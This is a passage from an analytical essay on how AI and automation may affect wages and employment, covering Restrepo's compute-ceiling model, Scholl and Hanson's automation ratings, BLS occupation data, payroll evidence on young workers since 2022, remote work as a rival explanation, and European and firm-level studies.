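| 999,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 | $50 | 0.1% |

Nobody in the table loses a job or takes a pay cut, yet nearly all the income ends up with the owners of computers. Restrepo's figures allow for a far more extreme result. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, all the world's computers at about 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate, and the long-run limit on computing power at perhaps 10⁵⁴. On those numbers, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers, but at the limit computers would have more than 10²⁶ times as much as the brains. The comparison is crude, because a machine may need much less computing than a brain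 to do a particular job.

The ceiling on wages also applies to supplementary work. People may keep all of this work, but only because their wages are lower than the cost of the computing that could replace them. If their wages rose above that cost, firms would automate the work.

### What the wage would buy

Whether an hourly wage of $0.50 would leave workers poor depends on prices. Restrepo shows that if labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, total wages will buy at least as much as they did before any automation by computers. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and went back to working as before, they could still produce what they used to. In a competitive economy, moving them can't raise total output, so they must already be contributing at least that much where they are, and their wages equal their contribution. If the average wage were $0.50,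 prices would have to be low enough that $0.50 bought at least as much as an hour's pay used to.

This reasoning fails if production also needs another scarce resource, such as land. The group in the zone would need fields, and would have to outbid everyone who wanted the same land for data centres or power plants. Restrepo answers that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and returns from such resources would still rise. That is reassuring for people who own land, but a tenant's wage might no longer cover her rent and food, which is the absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

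In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) think the benefit to workers is much less certain. Restrepo's result compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could leave workers worse off. They also warn that the owners of AI systems might become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute. Both points are important because the proof assumes competitive markets and doesn't show how any particular worker would fare.

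Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing can replace every kind of work. People watch sport partly because they care about human effort, so no amount of computing could fully replace an athlete. Where that is true, the cost of computing does not cap pay. Restrepo thinks enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether somebody with anxiety would insist on a human therapist if she always had access to a machine with perfect information about her and the skill of the world's best therapists. Both views seem right for their own examples, because football crowds want to see people play and patients mainly want to get better.

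Cost may also keep people in work for a long time before any of this happens. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that employing people would still be cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would make a system about a million times cheaper, so this is presumably true only of tasks that are extremely expensive to automate compared with a worker's pay. A likely example is a small task in a small business that would need a custom-built system.

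How wages reach the ceiling depends on what has been holding automation back. If the obstacle is a shortage of computing power, Restrepo finds that workers move gradually to their remaining tasks and wages change smoothly. If nobody yet knows how to write the software, wages can jump. People who do the last task in their field that machines can't do may earn a high premium, because only they can supply it. A radiologist in that position could be better paid than ever until somebody automates the task, when the premium would disappear at once.

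A forecast that people will keep their roles is therefore different from a forecast that they will keep the income from them. The growing number of radiologists and the stable number of translators support only the forecast about roles. In the table, the workers' share falls from half of all income to a thousandth while everyone stays employed. A count of jobs would miss this change, but Hanson's comparison of what people and machines earn would detect it. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today. In the last row of the table, output would fall by 0.05% if half of the workers stopped.

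## What employment records show about displacement

Employment records can show whether people are losing work to machines faster than they used to, but they may not show how well off people will be, because people might stay employed while their share of income shrinks to almost nothing.

Hanson expects steady displacement, in which machines take roughly the same share of old jobs each year. A few occupations shrink quickly, others grow, and most change slowly. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that a new kind of technology should break this pattern by changing how much automation there is, how fast it grows, and which kinds of jobs machines take over.

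Frey and Osborne claimed in a widely cited study that 47% of US jobs were at risk within about twenty years. An occupation that shrinks by 25% in each of two decades loses about 44% of its jobs, which is close to that share. In a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Handel found that about 15% of US occupations shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018, and that they held only 9% of all jobs at the start of that period. For forecasts like Frey and Osborne's to come true, such declines would have to become normal.

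Slower job growth alone doesn't show a break. US job growth fell from 10.5% between 1999 and 2009 to 6.6% between 2008 and 2018, partly because the working-age population was growing more slowly. A break can also start without layoffs, since a firm can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave.

### Ratings of automation from 1999 to 2019

Hanson had wanted somebody to track the automation of American jobs, and in December 2019 he and Keller Scholl published their own attempt, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. They used 1,505 expert reports that rated how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019, and looked for what best predicted those ratings.

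Scholl and Hanson started with pay and the number of people employed, because a firm has more to gain from automating work that costs it a lot. They added two measures that other researchers had built to predict which jobs machines would take next. Together these predictors had an R² of about 0.15, meaning they accounted for about 15% of the variation in the ratings. Scholl and Hanson also tried 251 job features from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations. The best 25 had an R² of about 0.55, and adding the earlier predictors raised it only slightly.

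The strongest single predictor of the ratings was whether equipment sets the pace of the work. Another was the importance of repeating the same tasks. These are signs of traditional mechanical automation, and they predicted the ratings as well at the end of the period as at the beginning. If machine learning had already changed which jobs machines could do, the best predictors would probably have changed too.

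Scholl and Hanson also found that jobs whose automation rating rose did not tend to lose pay or employment. Hanson reports in *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, that only one of six such relationships was statistically significant, and it suggested that employment rises with automation.

The average rating hardly changed over the twenty years, but Scholl and Hanson admit that the experts' standards may have drifted. In 1999 a rater might have called a travel agent's job highly automated because she booked flights on a computer. By 2019 another rater might have taken the computer for granted and given the same score to a job that used far more software. In that case automation could have grown a lot without changing the average rating.

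There is some reason to suspect that raters' standards for calling a job automated rose over the period. According to Overcoming Bias, job features changed in ways that should have raised automation by about a third of a standard deviation, yet the ratings showed no significant rise. This drift would affect the finding about which kinds of jobs machines take less, because that finding depends on comparing jobs with one another. If all raters raised their standards by the same amount, the order of the jobs would stay the same.

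Scholl and Hanson go too far when they suggest that workers have little to fear if an automation revolution comes. Their evidence covers twenty years of mostly traditional automation, so it can't show what would happen to pay once software could write letters and answer customers. In May 2025 Hanson added a note on Overcoming Bias saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data didn't change the results much. Those data would run to about 2024, when most firms had barely begun to use language models.

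### Jobs that forecasters expected machines to take

In an article for BLS, Handel studied the same question using 27 occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable to robots and AI. Together, these occupations had 33.5 million jobs in 2019, about a fifth of the US total. He separated those that earlier computers had probably not affected, such as lorry drivers and cleaners, from those they may already have affected, such as cashiers and telemarketers.

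| Occupations | Growth 1999–2009 | Growth 2008–2018 | Projected growth 2019–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US jobs | 10.5% | 6.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 little affected by earlier computers | 10.4% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| 17 that earlier computers may have affected | 7.1% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| All 27 | 8.5% | 7.5% | 1.6% |

From 2008 to 2018, when machine learning was advancing quickly, the 27 occupations grew slightly faster than employment as a whole. The 17 with a longer history of computing did worse, but they had already grown more slowly than average in the previous decade. Handel finds little support for a general acceleration in job losses.

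The last column is less reliable because it contains projections that BLS made before general language models arrived. BLS's earlier projection was close for the 27 occupations together (7.8% growth, against an actual 7.5%) but badly wrong for some of them. BLS projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 3% between 2008 and 2018, but it fell by 41%. BLS also projected a 22% increase in interpreters and translators, and the actual increase was 49%.

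Changes in how BLS classifies occupations may explain part of such errors. Still, the number of programmers was falling steeply long before a language model could write a working program, so a decline since 2022 in an occupation whose work AI can now do isn't necessarily a result of AI.

Handel's figures also can't separate the effects of automation from those of demand. As with radiologists, growing demand can keep people employed while machines take over part of their work, so a steady number of jobs is poor evidence that machines took over little of the work.

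### Moving to new work

Employment can also shift substantially between occupations without the total falling. In the occupations Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, employment grew by 17% overall, even though many of them were shrinking fast. He notes that the workforce has historically shifted to other occupations, many of them new.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also write in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* that new technology displaces some forms of work and that, after a period of adjustment, people move into forms for which demand is growing. They cite research by the economist David Autor and three co-authors on new kinds of work in the United States from 1940 to 2018. They think technology helps workers most when it creates new products, services and tasks that people are relatively good at.

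This history is reassuring about employment, but it also suggests that people's roles don't last. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs and loses 1% of its remaining old jobs each year, with a new kind of job replacing each one lost. Employment never falls, yet after fifty years about 40 of the 100 jobs are of kinds that didn't exist at the start. If the new jobs go mainly to people who are just starting work, hardly anyone has to change occupation in mid-career. Slow displacement is therefore easiest to cope with when young people can get the new jobs.

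### Young workers since 2022

Many economists treat OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start of the period in which language models could have affected jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes the usual kind of study. Researchers estimate how far AI could help with or take over each occupation's tasks, which is called the occupation's exposure, and then use employment records to check whether more exposed occupations have done worse. Exposure measures what AI might do in a job, which may be quite different from what an employer uses it for.

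Brynjolfsson and colleagues use some of the most detailed employment records, which come from the payroll company ADP. ADP runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. The researchers follow a fixed set of these firms up to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees in total each month, and divide occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

Employment in the whole sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

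The number of jobs involved is fairly small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A difference of 21 percentage points for those workers comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, or about a third of one percent a year. Even if AI caused the whole difference, jobs would be displaced more slowly than in the earlier example of Hanson's model, where steady displacement over 150 years takes two-thirds of one percent of jobs a year. The difference matters much more to the people affected, because it is concentrated in one age group.

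The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young people already in those occupations have become no more likely to leave or lose their jobs. This is nearly the reverse of what happened with American telephone operators, when the women already in the job did worse afterwards and the next cohort found other work. As the forecast about slow AI progress would suggest, people already in exposed jobs have so far mostly kept them, but that doesn't help people looking for their first job.

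The best evidence that AI is involved comes from comparing the ways people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to separate tasks that people hand over to the model from tasks that it helps them do. In occupations where people handed over tasks more often by one standard deviation, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and shrank further with age. In occupations where people mostly used AI for help, young workers did no worse, and workers over 40 did slightly better.

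They also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table shows the difference in employment growth since November 2022, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
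| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for education changes the figures substantially, while adjusting for interest rates, which began rising in 2022 and could have reduced hiring, changes them little. With all three adjustments, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero.

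It isn't clear whether to adjust for education, though. Language models may be best at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. But the pandemic may have left graduates less well prepared, and without the adjustment the resulting harm to their employment would be attributed to AI. These explanations are hard to separate with the data, because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workers in any of the least exposed occupations, so there are very few graduate jobs with little exposure to AI to use as a comparison.

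The pandemic also complicates the timing. In 2020, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, then fell back. By November 2022 it had returned roughly to its relative level of 2018 and 2019. It then fell about another 17 points, so the reversal of pandemic gains does not explain all of the decline.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in a national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. There, the most exposed fifth fell behind by only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data over a similar period. The two sources agree well about professional, information and financial services and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Some of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues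 rightly warn against applying the 19% to the whole country. They also say their figures are descriptive and don't estimate what AI caused.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* makes a simpler case against blaming AI. Graduates are more likely than other young people to work in exposed occupations, but unemployment has risen for both groups over the last three years, so something other than AI is probably hurting young workers in general. The comparison is weaker evidence that AI has had no effect, because young people without degrees also do exposed work, for example as receptionists and filing clerks. In the ADP data, exposed occupations with few graduates lost young workers while unexposed ones gained them.

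### Remote work as a rival explanation

Office jobs that a language model can help with can often be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that studies of AI exposure may have been measuring the effect of remote work. New employees are harder to supervise and teach when their manager rarely sees them, so a firm that has moved to remote work may prefer someone who already knows the job.

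One study uses records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When AI exposure is analyzed on its own, a rise of two standard deviations is associated with a fall of 4 to 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Exposure to remote work on its own gives about the same result. When both are included, the effect of remote work remains, while the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

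The arithmetic shows how this could happen. Let *a* be the true effect of AI exposure, *w* the true effect of exposure to remote work, and *ρ* the correlation between the two exposures, with both measured in standard deviations. A study that includes only AI exposure will then estimate

$$\hat{a} = a + \rho w$$

The rank correlation between their two main measures is 0.77. If *ρ* is about the same, the true AI effect *a* is zero and the remote-work effect *w* is −5 points, the study will still show an AI effect of about −3.9 points. A study of remote work alone could pick up an effect of AI in the same way.

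Lambert and Schindler therefore also examine what firms did. They matched firms, and separately regions, whose mix of occupations made them similarly likely to adopt remote work and AI. Those that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior people. This is better evidence than exposure, although a firm that chooses remote work may differ from its match in other ways.

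The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the relative fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. AI therefore can't have started the fall, though it could have prolonged it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by adding Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis, which reduced the gap only slightly. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. One possible reason for the different results is that the data differ. Payroll records give a worker's age, while Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and judged who was junior from position and work history.

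The ADP sample also includes jobs exposed to AI that people can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. Young people's employment grew more slowly in those jobs than in less exposed ones, so remote work can't easily explain the whole gap. But Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a separate paper by the economist Joshua Mask that supports Lambert and Schindler. Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, and no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

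Deming's title suggests that the two explanations may be partly the same. To let a junior employee work from home, a firm has to turn her work into written instructions and digital files, which a language model also needs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If remote work prepared these jobs for AI, a calculation that assigns each cause a separate share will miss their joint effect.

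Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market. They measured junior hiring relative to senior hiring, and only up to 2025. If AI had reduced hiring at every level by the same amount, their measure would not have shown the drop.

### Exposure and actual use in Europe

The newest results come from Germany, where on 9 November 2026 the ifo Institute published an indicator covering 140 occupations. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations has fallen by 14% since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Over the same period, total employment rose by 1.8% in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed. As in the American payroll data, employment of older workers in exposed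 jobs seems not to have fallen.

The ifo researchers don't claim that AI caused the fall. They say demographic change, longer education and the difficulty of starting a job remotely also need to be examined. The first two could reduce the number of 20- to 24-year-olds in full-time work even if employers wanted to hire as many as before.

Eurofound, an EU agency, reached a different conclusion in September. It grouped occupations by how much people in them use AI, which bears more directly on the dispute than exposure does, and covered all 27 EU countries from 2011 to 2025. According to Infobae, 30.3% of newly hired people aged 15 to 29 went into occupations with high AI use in 2025, up from 27.7% in 2019. Hiring has slowed across age groups since 2022. The hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for the young, a relative drop of 11%, and from 10.2% to 8.9% for people aged 30 to 49, a relative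 drop of 13%.

Both results could be right. In the American data, the fall in employment is concentrated among workers under 26. Eurofound's wider age range could hide a similar fall among the youngest, since a 29-year-old may have ten years of work experience. A European average could also hide a fall in Germany. Grouping occupations by AI use has its own weakness, since an occupation may use AI heavily because it is modern and growing.

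### Firms that use AI

In September 2023, only 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. Firms can't easily replace workers with a technology they don't use, so AI is unlikely to have affected employment much before late 2023. By then, the job market for recent graduates had already been getting worse for years compared with that for other workers.

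Low AI adoption among firms doesn't quite rule out displacement. A share of firms counts a corner shop the same as a bank with 50,000 staff, and employees may use AI without the firm's knowledge. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which close to half of US workers had adopted AI. Employers might also have held off hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon.

Researchers can better estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing firms that adopt it with firms that don't. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) reports on a study of more than 21,000 US firms by the finance company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. Entry-level employment at the firms that spent most on AI grew by 12% in the two years after adoption. In Denmark, as Lambert and Schindler note, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use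 to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

These studies are a useful check on those that rely on exposure, because if AI replaces junior workers, the firms that use it most should be the first to stop hiring them. The Danish result is the more convincing of the two, because heavy spending on AI may just be a sign that a firm is growing. A firm about to expand has both the money for new software and a reason to recruit.

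Comparing firms can also miss jobs that AI displaces elsewhere. Suppose two insurance companies each employ 100 clerks. One adopts AI, cuts its prices and wins customers from the other. It hires 12 more clerks, while its rival lays off 40. A study of the two firms would show employment growing by 12% at the firm with AI and falling by 40% at the firm without it, even though AI had reduced the total number of clerks in the industry by 28.
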